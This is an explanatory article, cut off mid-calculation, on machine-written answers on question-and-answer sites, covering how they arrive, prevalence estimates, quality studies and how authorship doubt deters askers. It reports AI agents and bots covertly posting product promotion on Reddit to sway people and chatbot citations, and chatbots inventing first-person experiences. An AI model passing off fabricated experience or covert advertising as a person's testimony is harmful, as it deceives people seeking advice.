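# Machine-written answers on question-and-answer sites and what they do to people seeking advice

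## How question-and-answer sites work and how machine-written answers reach them

On a question-and-answer site, people post questions and other people answer them, usually unpaid, on pages that anybody can read. Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora are among the largest in English. Stack Exchange is a network of more than 170 sites, each on one subject. Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened the first, the programming site Stack Overflow, in 2008. Reddit is a collection of discussion forums, called subreddits, many of which are for advice on law, money, illness or love. Quora takes questions on any subject.

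For most of their history, a sensible reply on any of these sites had to come from a person. Spam software could not write a plausible reply to a particular question, but ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, could. Since then, any reply may be a machine-written answer, meaning one whose text comes mainly from an AI language model (a program that produces prose by predicting which words come next), regardless of who posted it.

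### Asking, answering and sorting

On Stack Overflow, someone whose program will not run writes a title, describes the fault, pastes in the code and adds tags for the language. The question has to be narrow, and members with enough standing can close one that is too broad or calls for opinions. Anyone may answer. Readers vote each answer up or down, which largely determines the order on the page, and the asker may mark the answer that solved the problem as accepted. An upvote adds ten points to the author's reputation, a running total shown beside their name, and acceptance adds fifteen. As their reputation grows, members gain privileges such as the right to vote and, later, the right to edit other people's posts.

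Answers are often edited after they are posted. Liu (2026), in *Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange*, examined the revision histories of 170 of the network's sites, excluding Stack Overflow. On the median site, 27 percent of answers were revised by the answer's author within 30 days, and 6 percent by somebody else. The sites also have moderators, volunteers who delete posts and suspend accounts.

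Reddit is closer to conversation. Replies are comments that nest under one another. Votes move them up or down and give their authors karma, a looser form of reputation. Reddit has no accepted answer, though some subreddits ask the poster to mark a thread as solved. Each subreddit has its own volunteer moderators, who write and enforce its rules. Volunteers made more than 52 percent of all removals of posts and comments in the second half of 2025, according to the company's count in The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

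Quora puts more weight on the writer. Answers appear under a profile, often with credentials ("nurse for 20 years"), and readers can follow writers. Software ranks the answers, partly by votes, and nobody marks one as accepted. The company's own staff and software do most of the moderation.

Asking is free, but it takes time to write a clear question and wait for an answer. In 2011 Stack Overflow members answered 92 percent of questions, in a median time of 11 minutes, but a question on a small site can sit for days. A person who wants help with a rash, a debt or a marriage also has to describe it to strangers on a public page. For *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) chose not to collect members' posting histories because their sample included forums for grief and for survivors of abuse, where following single accounts could reveal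 who people were.

The reply may also be rude, or never come. A 2023 analysis of 968 posts by new Stack Overflow users found that 49 percent were closed, ignored, or marked down without explanation. In a 2013 count, 75 percent of users had asked only one question, perhaps because they got the help they needed or because the experience put them off. A good-faith asker, someone who posts a real question because they want help, puts up with this because they expect someone who knows the answer to read it.

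### How a machine gets into the thread

People most often picture machine-written answers reaching these sites through a member who pastes them in. For example, someone asks a home-repair forum why a radiator stays cold at the bottom. A member who has never opened a radiator copies the question into ChatGPT and posts the reply without saying where it came from.

An AI-assisted answer looks much the same as a pasted reply but draws on the knowledge of the person posting it. Suppose a heating engineer in Warsaw sees the same question, knows the cause, writes the explanation in Polish and has a chatbot translate it. The chatbot supplies only the English wording. There is no sharp line between this case and the pasted reply, because a member may half know the answer, let the chatbot fill in the rest, and check some of it.

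Other accounts are run by bots. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* covers ReplyGuy, a commercial tool that does this. The customer enters a company name and web address, the software suggests keywords, and a bot uses them to find threads on Reddit and Twitter and post replies that promote the product. To the person who asked, the bot looks like another member with an opinion.

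Finally, the platform itself may generate an answer and label it. beSpacific's *Reddit turns 20, and it's going big on AI* describes one such tool, Reddit Answers, through an extract from The Verge. The tool uses the site's old posts to write replies to users' queries. Readers can see from the label that a machine wrote the reply, but not who wrote the posts it draws on, which could include comments that bots planted recently.

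### Why anyone posts them

Reputation is the obvious motive for posting machine-written answers. Points do not depend on the work behind an answer, and one of the quickest ways to collect them on Stack Overflow is to answer first, which a chatbot makes easier. Members also have little reason to expect voters to penalise machine text. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) compared the scores of Reddit comments that a detector (software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text) flagged as machine-written with the scores of human comments from the same subreddit and month. In 76 of 102 comparisons there was no consistent difference. The flagged comments did better in 25, ten of them in the forum r/relationship_advice, and worse in one. The study did not match comments by topic or by how well known the author was, so the higher scores may be due to the kinds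 of threads where people use chatbots.

Some people post machine-written answers because they want to help. They see an unanswered question and can get a plausible reply from a chatbot in seconds. But a helper who needed the chatbot often can't recognize its mistakes. Stack Overflow's moderators gave a similar reason when they banned answers from ChatGPT five days after its release. Liu reports that, according to the moderators, the answers read well, were often wrong and arrived faster than volunteers could check them.

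The newest motive is to influence chatbots rather than the person asking. Reddit has licensed its content to OpenAI and Google, and chatbots draw on it for recommendations (Axios, *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore*, 2025). A company that plants a comment praising its product can therefore hope that a chatbot will later repeat the praise as the opinion of ordinary people. Marketers call this generative engine optimisation. Koebler's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (2026) reported that sellers of peptides, compounds popular with people who experiment on their own bodies, had spammed the subreddit r/biohackers for this purpose. According to *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, marketing firms posted the spam using AI agents, which are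 programs that carry out tasks on their own.

Shanzila Ahmed, whose startup ReachLLM sells this service, told Bloomberg, in the story that The Star carried, that ChatGPT had cited some of the agency's Reddit posts within a day of their going up. Some customers in niche industries had founded their own subreddits, which made them the moderators. Reddit takes many such posts down, and Ahmed's response was to keep posting new ones. The tactic may be becoming less effective, since Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reported in August that Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations had dropped. Meanwhile, people with real questions about peptides come across advertisements written for chatbots to read.

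### How common they are

Nobody can count machine-written answers directly, because often only the poster knows whether a machine wrote the answer. Researchers estimate how common these answers are, mostly with detection software, and the estimates differ greatly between platforms.

The highest estimates are for Quora. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector on the output of 12 language models and on human text from before 2022, then ran it on 245,131 Quora answers and 982,440 Reddit comments. The share of Quora answers flagged as machine-written was around 2 percent in early 2022 and rose to 15 percent in December of that year, the month after ChatGPT appeared. It peaked at 38.95 percent in August 2023 and was close to 20 percent in September and October 2024, when the data end. On Reddit the flagged share never passed 3 percent.

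How far to trust such numbers depends on the detector's errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a study of the open web, counts an account of those errors among the requirements for a valid estimate. The usual correction is short:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is the proportion of human texts that the detector wrongly flags, and the catch rate is the proportion of machine texts that it correctly flags. Sun and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 1.70 percent on Reddit and 1.36 percent on Quora. If the detector caught every machine-written text, correcting for false alarms would lower their overall Reddit figure for the end of the period from 2.45 percent to below 1 percent, so most of the flagged comments would be human. Quora's figure would fall only slightly, from 19.8 to 18.7 percent.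 If the detector caught only half of the machine-written texts, Quora's true share would be about 38 percent. The detector did far better than that on test material, but nobody knows its catch rate on answers that people have reworded before posting.

A second difficulty can't be corrected with a formula. Sun and colleagues trained their detector to treat both answers written from scratch by a model and human posts polished by one as machine text, so the Warsaw engineer's answers would count as machine-written. The one-in-five figure for Quora therefore combines machine-written and AI-assisted answers in unknown proportions.

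La Cava and colleagues studied Reddit more strictly. They took 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024, kept only comments of at least 250 tokens (roughly 190 words), and flagged a comment only when the detector put the probability of machine authorship at 99 percent. The length limit left 9 million of 38 million comments. The flagged share was low overall, but in July 2023 it peaked at 6.3 percent in r/askscience and 7.7 percent in r/malefashionadvice. It was minimal in r/SuicideWatch and r/mentalhealth. The highest peak, 8.5 percent in r/teenagers, is less reliable because the detector was already flagging comments there before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues attribute those early flags to cruder software, but unpunctuated, repetitive teenage prose could also produce false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 99 to 95 percent doubled the estimate.

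Ibrahim and Zaki scored 274,411 Reddit posts, dated up to November 2025, by how predictable the wording was to a language model. They compared the change in average score since 2021–22 in advice forums with the change in hobby forums such as r/knitting, without labelling single posts. This method, difference-in-differences, cancels any detector bias that stays constant. Scores fell in both groups, but by 0.053 units less in the advice forums. To convert this gap into posts, they had four models write posts to real titles. Posts by OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.48 units above human posts, which gives about 2 extra machine-written posts in every hundred (0.053 ÷ 2.48). The same calculation with the hardest model to detect gives 3.4.

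They found no such rise in comments, where the answers are. This is only weakly reassuring, because their main detector could barely tell comments by three of the four models from human ones, and a second detector still missed two of those three. The method also cannot detect any growth that advice and hobby forums share, so it gives no overall percentage for Reddit.

Between April and June 2026, a browser extension from Pangram, a company that sells an AI detector and so has a stake in the subject, scanned over a million posts that users scrolled past on five platforms. According to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*, 98 percent of Reddit replies were human-written, but 13 percent of Reddit posts longer than 250 words were entirely AI-generated. People who install a detector probably avoid AI-written material, and for that reason Pangram's chief executive,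 Max Spero, called the results a lower bound in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*.

No comparable percentage exists for Stack Exchange. Liu tracked 56 words that language models overuse, among them *crucial*, *ensure* and *furthermore*, in 3.8 million answers. From the spring of 2023, these words appeared about 14 percent more often than their earlier trend predicted, while none of 1,000 comparison lists of ordinary words rose more than about 7 percent. *Delve*, the most notorious of the 56, did not rise at all. The rise was steep on sites where authors seldom revise their answers and absent where they often do. This is good evidence that something changed, but it doesn't show what share of answers are machine-written, because a machine-written answer may contain none of the 56 words and people use them too.

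*Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer 54,575 Stack Overflow questions and measured how closely members' answers resembled the machine's over time. Resemblance is consistent with members using a chatbot, but it cannot prove that they used one for any particular answer, because correct answers to the same programming question tend to look alike.

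Someone who asks a question on Reddit today will most likely get answers from people, while someone who asks on Quora has a fair chance of getting one from a machine. Neither can be sure who or what wrote the answers. Does a site become less useful to people who ask there once any answer might be machine-written, and do people who know this ask less?

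## Whether it matters who wrote an answer if the answer is good

One view is that the site loses nothing. Someone whose radiator stays cold at the bottom wants a warm room. If they learn from a pasted reply that sludge has settled in the radiator, and how to flush it out, the room gets warm. It makes no difference that the member who pasted the reply has never opened a radiator. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

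1. An answer is worth what it does for the person who asked.
2. The same words do the same for that person, whoever wrote them.
3. Machine-written answers are on average at least as good as the ones people write.
4. So an asker who gets a machine-written answer in place of a human one loses, on average, nothing.

Stack Overflow already works largely on the principle that a good answer's author doesn't matter, since eight good lines of code from a stranger can go to the top of the page. People don't think less of a cake recipe when they learn that its author was a thief. By the same argument, the comfort someone takes from a kind reply is part of what the answer did for them, and the same words should comfort them just as well when a machine wrote them.

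### What askers gain

An answer on a forum can take days, but a chatbot replies in seconds, including to questions that people skip. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (2026) used 170 student questions, only 134 of which had a valid answer from a teacher.

A chatbot doesn't tire of a beginner's follow-up questions. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, which compared replies from ChatGPT and doctors, the chatbot's replies contained more praise for seeking help and more encouragement to ask again. People who dread being judged may find this a relief. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked 1,894 people what they would expect from telling a human or a chatbot about an emotional experience. They expected the human to be more supportive but also more judgmental, and the gap in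 judgment was larger. A chatbot can also reply in the language of someone who reads English poorly, and an engineer in Warsaw can use one to help people who read no Polish.

Most of these gains don't depend on the forum, though. Anyone who wants a fast, patient reply can get one from a chatbot. A person who posts on a forum in 2026 has often chosen not to use a chatbot, or has tried one without getting an answer, so a pasted reply gives them something they could already have had. The gains go mainly to people who can't or won't use a chatbot, and to later readers who find the thread through a search.

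### Whether machine answers are as good

The best-known evidence that machine-written answers are good comes from medicine. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly selected 195 questions that doctors had answered on r/AskDocs, a subreddit where volunteers with medical credentials checked by moderators answer the public's questions. All the questions dated from October 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The team put the same questions to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals compared each pair of replies without knowing which was which, and they preferred the chatbot's in 78.6 percent of 585 evaluations. Averaged across raters, 78.5 percent of the chatbot's replies scored good or very good for quality, against 22.1 percent of the doctors'. For empathy, the figures were 45.1 and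 4.6 percent.

The raters preferred the chatbot by a wide margin, but length explains part of the gap. The doctors were volunteers who wrote 52 words on average, while the chatbot produced 211. Against the longest quarter of the doctors' replies, the raters preferred the chatbot 62 percent of the time. They also didn't always prefer the reply they scored higher for quality. When someone asked about a head injury, a doctor replied with a bare list of danger signs. The list scored higher than the chatbot's reply (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5), but all three raters still preferred the chatbot's. The raters were co-authors of the study, nobody scored accuracy separately, and no patients rated the replies. When *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the comparison with a large sample of online participants, they too rated the chatbot's replies higher.

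ChatGPT did much worse on programming questions. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023) pasted 517 Stack Overflow questions into the free version, which also ran on GPT-3.5, and checked the answers sentence by sentence. They found incorrect information in 52 percent of the answers and unnecessary text in 77 percent. The most common error was missing the point of the question. Errors appeared in 45 percent of answers to the most-viewed questions and 58 percent of answers to the least-viewed, probably because the training data contained less about obscure topics. Twelve programmers, most of them students, then compared some of these answers with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's 35 percent of the time and overlooked its errors 39 percent of the time, although they could run the code and search the web.

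Kabir and colleagues did not check human answers the same way, so there is no human figure to compare with their 52 percent. Human answers are sometimes wrong too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, estimated that 58.4 percent of the site's out-of-date answers were already out of date when posted, and found that members updated only about a fifth of such answers. The accepted mark is not a sure guide to the best answer either. Evaluators in *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) read pairs of answers without seeing names or votes, and their choice matched the accepted answer 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing.

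Both GPT-3.5 studies are now out of date. Researchers have kept publishing results on models of that age, but we can learn little from them about the answers people paste today. For example, *LLMs and Stack Overflow discussions* (Da Silva, Samhi and Khomh, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA-2.

The medical comparison has moved further in the machine's favour. In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026) went back to r/AskDocs in June 2025 and took the 50 newest questions, with the most upvoted doctor's reply to each. They gave the same questions to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and four doctors rated every reply in ten areas, including accuracy, safety and empathy. More than 90 percent of ratings were favourable in nine of the ten areas for Gemini and in seven for GPT-5. For the doctors' replies, at least 45 percent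 of ratings were unfavourable in nine areas. The raters belonged to the research team, and a two-line reply from a volunteer was bound to do badly on completeness. Cornelisse and colleagues did not treat the doctors' replies as a measure of how good doctors are, but those replies are a fair sample of what an asker on that forum gets.

*Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of advice on drug treatment, found the opposite, with doctors ahead of ChatGPT. Its raters, who ranged from beginners to experts, recognised the chatbot's replies in at least 69 of 70 cases. If raters can do that, hiding the author's name does not make a comparison blind, and this could have swayed the results of Ayers and colleagues in either direction. People can still prefer an answer they recognise as machine-written. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 people compared AI answers with real ones from online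 platforms. They judged the AI answer the less human-looking of the two in 93.3 percent of comparisons and preferred it in 60.4 percent.

In programming, machine answers have caught up with human ones on correctness but are still too long. *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* gave Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 3.32 out of 5, against 2.925 for the teachers. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Over-Answer*, had 19 engineers compare accepted Stack Overflow answers about hardware design with answers from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.5. The engineers found the machine's answer more readable for 58.3 percent of 363 questions. But they marked 65.7 percent of machine answers as redundant, usually because they offered several alternative solutions, against 4.4 percent of human ones. About half the machine answers did not fully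 cover the accepted solution, though they were not necessarily wrong, since a problem can have several good fixes. The engineers could also see which answer came from a machine, which may have affected their judgments. Still, a person who knows hardware tends to name one fix, which saves the reader from having to work out which of several to try.

Scores on old questions also overstate models' ability. *Beyond Code Snippets* (2026) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Stack Overflow questions and attributed much of their success to training data that included the same questions and their human answers. A model that succeeds this way is partly repeating what a member wrote years ago.

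All these experiments put the full question to a known model and pass on its answer. A member who pastes a machine-written answer may use a weak model, leave out part of the question or choose badly among several fixes. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* comes closer to what happens on the site. Since ChatGPT's release, members who mostly read and ask have posted answers more like ChatGPT's. Askers have accepted a smaller share of these members' answers and a larger share of those from established answerers. Possible reasons include inaccuracy and askers' growing preference for familiar names. On questions that public knowledge can settle, a current model used with care probably matches or beats the typical volunteer, but it is much less certain that the answers members actually paste do.

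### "It worked for me"

A reply such as "I had the same rash, and it went when I changed washing powder" is useful because it reports something that happened. A chatbot can produce the same sentence, but if it made up the event, the reply gives the reader no evidence that changing washing powder helps.

Suppose that changing the powder clears up 60 percent of rashes if powder is the cause, and that 20 percent clear up anyway if it isn't. An honest report of success is then three times as likely if powder is the cause, so a reader who started at even odds should become 75 percent confident that it is. In practice the shift is smaller, because people with a success to report are keener to post. A machine-written report of success is about equally likely to appear whether or not powder causes rashes, so it should hardly change the reader's mind, but a reader who mistakes it for a person's report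 will still go to 75 percent. Real reports did go into the model's training data, so the machine's sentence may be weak evidence, but the reader can't tell how many reports there were and may have read some of them already.

Philosophers call what people tell one another *testimony*, and they disagree about why anyone should believe it. David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), held that we trust witnesses because we have found that their reports usually match the facts. On that account, we could also trust a machine if it has a good record on the kind of question at hand.

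Richard Moran argued in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) that being told something is different from having evidence of it. A footprint is evidence that somebody passed, but a person who tells you that somebody passed gives you their word and takes responsibility for its being true, so you have a complaint against them if it is false. Machine text can at best be evidence in the way a footprint is, because nobody gave their word.

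The best argument for accepting machine-written answers draws on Jennifer Lackey's *Learning from Words* (2008), which imagines a teacher who privately rejects the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately because the job requires it. The pupils still come to know the theory. On this view, the statement has to be reliable, but the speaker's state of mind needn't matter. This seems right for facts anybody could look up, and it supports the claim that the same words are equally useful whoever wrote them. It doesn't help with the rash, because "I had the same rash" is a statement about the speaker. A machine has no skin, so the statement is false however reliable the machine generally is.

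Accountability also has a practical side. A member who has fixed the radiator can say which valve they turned and admit a mistake when someone points it out. Someone interviewed for *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) said, "AI answers are fast, but I can't verify who said it." Several interviewees went to a chatbot first for quick facts and kept the forums for questions about experience.

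Pasting a chatbot's reply doesn't always remove accountability. If the heating engineer checks and corrects the draft before posting it, someone competent has vouched for it, and the asker has lost little. *PeerPen* (2026) tested a writing assistant for people who reply to others in online mental health communities. It similarly found that whether writers felt a reply was their own depended more on who had started and directed the writing than on how much of the text came from the AI.

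### Replies labelled human or machine

An asker may also want to be heard by a person. Researchers can test directly whether the author matters here by keeping the words the same and changing only who readers believe wrote them.

Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, tested whether people rate a reply differently when they think a human wrote it, in nine studies with more than 6,000 participants. In the basic version, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited a minute for a reply. Half believed another participant was writing it, and half believed an AI was. An AI wrote every reply. Those who believed a human had written the reply rated it as more empathic by 0.34 standard deviations, so the average rating in the "human" group was higher than about 63 percent of ratings in the "AI" group. Zhao (2025),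 in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, reran the study with a newer model and 272 people and found a somewhat larger gap of 0.47. Both of Zhao's groups rated the replies above 8 out of 10 on average, so people still liked the replies when they knew an AI had written them.

When Rubin and colleagues had the AI write replies that showed understanding of the situation, the label made almost no difference, but it mattered when the replies expressed shared feeling or concern. This is reasonable, because a reader can check from the words alone whether a reply shows an understanding of their situation, but "I feel for you" is a claim about its author. People interviewed for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) made a related point, describing a chatbot's empathy as an aggregate of human experiences that isn't grounded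 in one person's life.

However, the words can matter more than the label. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, gave people who had described a difficult situation a reply written by a human or an AI, and labelled it as one or the other. The AI's replies made recipients feel more heard and better understood, but the AI label made them feel less so. When the labels were honest, these effects cancelled out and people felt equally heard by either. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) cites a pooled estimate, from 19 effect sizes, that AI text scores about 0.54 standard deviations higher than human text on perceived empathy. That is larger than the drop caused by the AI label in either Rubin's study or Zhao's.

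Some studies find no penalty for text labeled as AI-written. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), participants rated relationship advice from an AI above advice from people, whatever the label. The political messages in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* shifted readers' support for a policy by nearly 10 points out of 100, and an AI label made no significant difference. Readers can weigh an argument for a policy without knowing who wrote it. Advice falls between such arguments and the personal responses Rubin studied. Participants in the relationship study were judging written advice, whereas Rubin's participants had told their own stories and were waiting for somebody to respond.

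People don't always choose the kind of reply they rate highest. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants draw a caring reply from one of two truthfully labelled decks, one human and one AI. Participants mostly chose the human deck, yet rated the AI replies higher when they drew them. Since only those who chose the AI deck rated its replies, they may have been the people who like such replies. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem by asking participants whether they wanted to talk to a person or an AI, then assigning them to one at random and telling them which. Only those who had asked for the AI rated its support as better than a person's. Someone who posts in a support forum has in effect asked for people, so the high average ratings for AI replies may not apply to them.

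In another of Rubin's studies, participants could choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. According to Nautilus, 40 percent were willing to wait, for up to two years, and 60 percent took the chatbot. Agreeing to wait is easier than waiting, so 40 percent probably overstates how many would actually do it. *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's account of the research from a co-author's institution, includes a more telling detail. Some participants chose to wait just so that a human would read their story, with no reply to follow, so no answer, however good, could have given them what they wanted.

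The advantage of an undisclosed machine answer lasts only while the reader is mistaken about who wrote it. A defender of machine answers can still point out that nobody labels them on a forum, and in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, the highest empathy ratings went to chatbot replies that participants believed a doctor had written. But according to USC Marshall, the business school where Yin, Jia and Wakslak did their work, recipients felt less heard once they learned that a message came from AI.

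### Three advisers or one

So far the comparison has been between one answer and another, but people who ask on a forum usually hope for several. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time, with mistakes that have nothing to do with one another. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

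If three advisers are each right 70 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78.4 percent of the time. If all three replies are instead one model's answer, also right 70 percent of the time, reworded by three members, they are all right or all wrong, so the majority does no better than a single reply. Two copies and one independent person also reach only 70 percent, because the copies always outvote the person.

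Agreement among copies misleads the asker even more. Three independent advisers who are each right 70 percent of the time all give the right answer 34.3 percent of the time (0.7³) and all give the wrong one 2.7 percent of the time (0.3³). When they agree, they are right about 93 percent of the time (0.343 ÷ 0.370). Three copies always agree but are still right only 70 percent of the time. An asker who mistakes the copies for three independent people will be 93 percent sure of an answer that is only 70 percent likely to be right.

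A more accurate model can make up for the loss of independent answers. A model that is right 80 percent of the time does better alone than the majority of the three people, and current models may well be that accurate on many questions. Human answers still help, because one such model and two independent people who are each right 70 percent of the time reach a correct majority in 82.6 percent of cases, compared with 80 percent for three copies of the model. The asker could also have got the model's answer without the forum.

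Real threads fall between fully independent replies and exact copies. Members read earlier replies before they write and repeat the same folklore, so human advisers are never fully independent. A model can give different answers to the same question on different days, so pasted replies aren't perfect copies. But as more members use the same few models, the replies in a thread become more like copies of each other, and readers can't tell from the page how far this has gone.

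### Four questions

Authorship matters least to a programmer whose code throws an error, because they can run the suggested fix and see whether the error goes away. One working answer is enough, so they lose little if the others are copies. Authorship matters more when a quick test doesn't reveal the fault. Zhang and colleagues mention answers that recommend an outdated security protocol, and Hu and colleagues mention hardware code whose timing errors surface only late in the design. In those cases the asker has to rely on somebody's judgment, and experienced people are more likely to add a warning. Kabir and colleagues found that human answers mentioned risks more often than ChatGPT's did, though the model they tested is now old.

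Someone who feels sick every morning after starting a drug usually has two kinds of question. The first is whether the nausea is a known effect and whether it is dangerous. The answers are public knowledge, and a current model may well give a fuller and safer reply than a hurried volunteer, despite the study that found doctors gave better drug advice. The second is what the nausea was like for other people, including whether it wore off and how they managed at work in the meantime. Trial averages are often a better guide than three anecdotes, since people who had no trouble seldom post. But an average doesn't show how somebody got through a morning shift, and a model that invents a patient to fill that gap gives the reader a false case to plan around.

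For someone deciding whether to leave a partner, the evidence on ratings favours the machine. AI relationship advice did well under either label, in line with the votes that La Cava and colleagues counted in r/relationship_advice. A chatbot's even tone may also help someone who is ashamed to ask. But a high rating on the day is poor evidence about a decision that takes years to judge, and no experiment has followed people for that long. The asker can't test the advice the way a programmer tests code. They partly want to hear from people who left, or who stayed and regretted it, and to see whether strangers with different lives agree. Twenty commenters telling them to leave should weigh heavily, but if most of them pasted the question into the same chatbot, the twenty replies should count for about as much as one, and the asker has no way to know whether that happened.

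The argument that authorship doesn't matter fails most completely when someone is choosing a mattress. A machine can state facts such as the dimensions and the type of foam, but these are already on the manufacturer's page. The asker needs a report from someone who has slept on the mattress for four years and can say whether it sags. The asker can't check this before buying, and a machine has no such experience to report. Independence also matters, because five enthusiastic reviews are strong evidence if they come from five owners but advertising if one marketing bot posted them all. A chatbot can still help by gathering owners' reviews and linking to them, so that the asker can see that they come from people who have slept on the mattress.

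## How doubt about authorship lowers the value of every answer

Five honest reviews from people who have slept on a mattress are worth less to a reader who suspects that a bot wrote some of them. She can't tell which ones, so she gives each one less weight. This uncertainty about whether a person wrote a post is authorship doubt, and it can make her doubt posts that people did write.

George Akerlof described a version of this problem among used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), a lemon being a car with hidden faults. Suppose buyers would pay up to $10,000 for a sound car and up to $4,000 for a lemon, and owners of sound cars would sell for no less than $8,000. If half the cars on offer are lemons and buyers can't tell which, they will offer at most the average, $7,000. Owners of sound cars then keep them, although both sides would have gained from a sale. Only lemons remain on sale,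 and buyers soon offer no more than $4,000.

Forum answers are free, so doubt about authorship can't lower their price, but it can discourage people from asking. Posting a question takes time and sometimes means the discomfort of describing a rash or a marriage to strangers, and someone who expects less in return may decide not to do it. Experienced members who stop answering when their effort no longer shows are like Akerlof's owners of sound cars, who won't sell at a price that doesn't reflect the car's quality.

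A market with this problem can still work if sellers have a way to show quality. Michael Spence explained how in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An employer can't see an applicant's ability but can see a degree. If able people find a degree easier to get, it may be worth the effort only for them, and the degree is then evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. Stafford gives the general condition in *When trusted signals collapse*, a blog post about AI and hiring. A signal stays reliable only if it is harder for fakers to produce than for honest people.

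A long, careful forum reply used to be decent evidence that its author knew the subject and had read the question. A heating engineer could explain in five minutes why a radiator stays cold at the bottom and which valve to turn on the asker's model. Somebody who had never opened a radiator would have needed an hour of reading to write anything as convincing, and few would have done that for ten points. Now either of them can get such a reply from a chatbot in seconds. The reply may well be correct, but its detail is no longer evidence about the person who posted it.

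### When a question stops being worth asking

The effect on an asker's decision is easiest to see with numbers. The ones below are invented, and only illustrate the reasoning.

A woman feels sick every morning after starting a drug, and wants to know how other people coped. A reply from someone who has taken the drug is worth 10 to her, and a machine-written reply is worth 4. Writing the post and waiting cost her 5. A chatbot would give her the 4 at once, for nothing. If she expects one reply, and *p* is the share of replies she expects to be machine-written, posting is worth:

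10 × (1 − *p*) + 4 × *p* − 5 = 5 − 6*p*

She posts only if this is more than the 4 she can get from the chatbot, which requires *p* to be below one in six, or about 17 percent. So she can stay away even when most replies are good and written by humans.

Whether she posts or asks the chatbot depends on the share of machine-written replies she expects, whatever the true share is. Suppose that machines write 2 percent of the replies on her forum, but that she has read alarming stories and believes the figure is 30 percent. She expects 3.2 from posting, so she asks the chatbot and gets 4, when posting would have given her 4.88 on average. Her doubt leaves her 0.88 worse off, although nearly every reply would have come from a person. She can also guess too low. If she believes the share is 5 percent when it is 20, she posts expecting 4.7 and gets 3.8 on average, slightly less than the chatbot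 would have given her.

The same reasoning gives a threshold for any question:

highest share she will accept = (human reply − cost of posting − chatbot's answer) ÷ (human reply − machine reply)

If the burden of posting were 2 instead of 5, because the question was short and not embarrassing, she would accept a share of up to two in three. But if chatbots improved so that their answers were worth 5 both on the forum and off it, the share she would accept would drop to zero. As the free alternative improves, less doubt is enough to keep her from posting.

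For someone in distress who wants only to hear from a person, a chatbot's answer is worth nothing. If a machine-written reply to their post is also worth nothing, they will post as long as they expect fewer than half the replies to be machine-written. But a subreddit moderator interviewed for *PeerPen*, the study of a writing assistant for mental health forums, thought that a person in crisis might feel worse on learning that a helper had used AI than if nobody had replied. If such a reply does as much harm (−10) as a human one does good, they will post only if they expect fewer than a quarter of the replies to be machine-written.

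Suppose the woman with the drug only wants to know whether she can take it with grapefruit juice. The chatbot's answer is worth 9 to her, a volunteer's is worth 8, and posting still subtracts 5. Posting therefore gets her 3 if every reply on the forum is human and 4 if every reply is a pasted chatbot answer. Asking the chatbot directly gets her 9, so she never posts, whatever share of the replies she believes are pasted. This shift of questions from forums to chatbots is called substitution, and it would happen even if nobody had ever posted a machine-written answer.

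Doubt also lowers the value of the replies that people do get. An honest report of a cure should make the reader with the rash 75 percent sure that washing powder is to blame, given the earlier success rates of 60 and 20 percent. Now suppose he believes that machines write a quarter of the replies, and that they report success 40 percent of the time whatever the cause. He should then think the report only 2.2 times as likely if powder is to blame, instead of three times:

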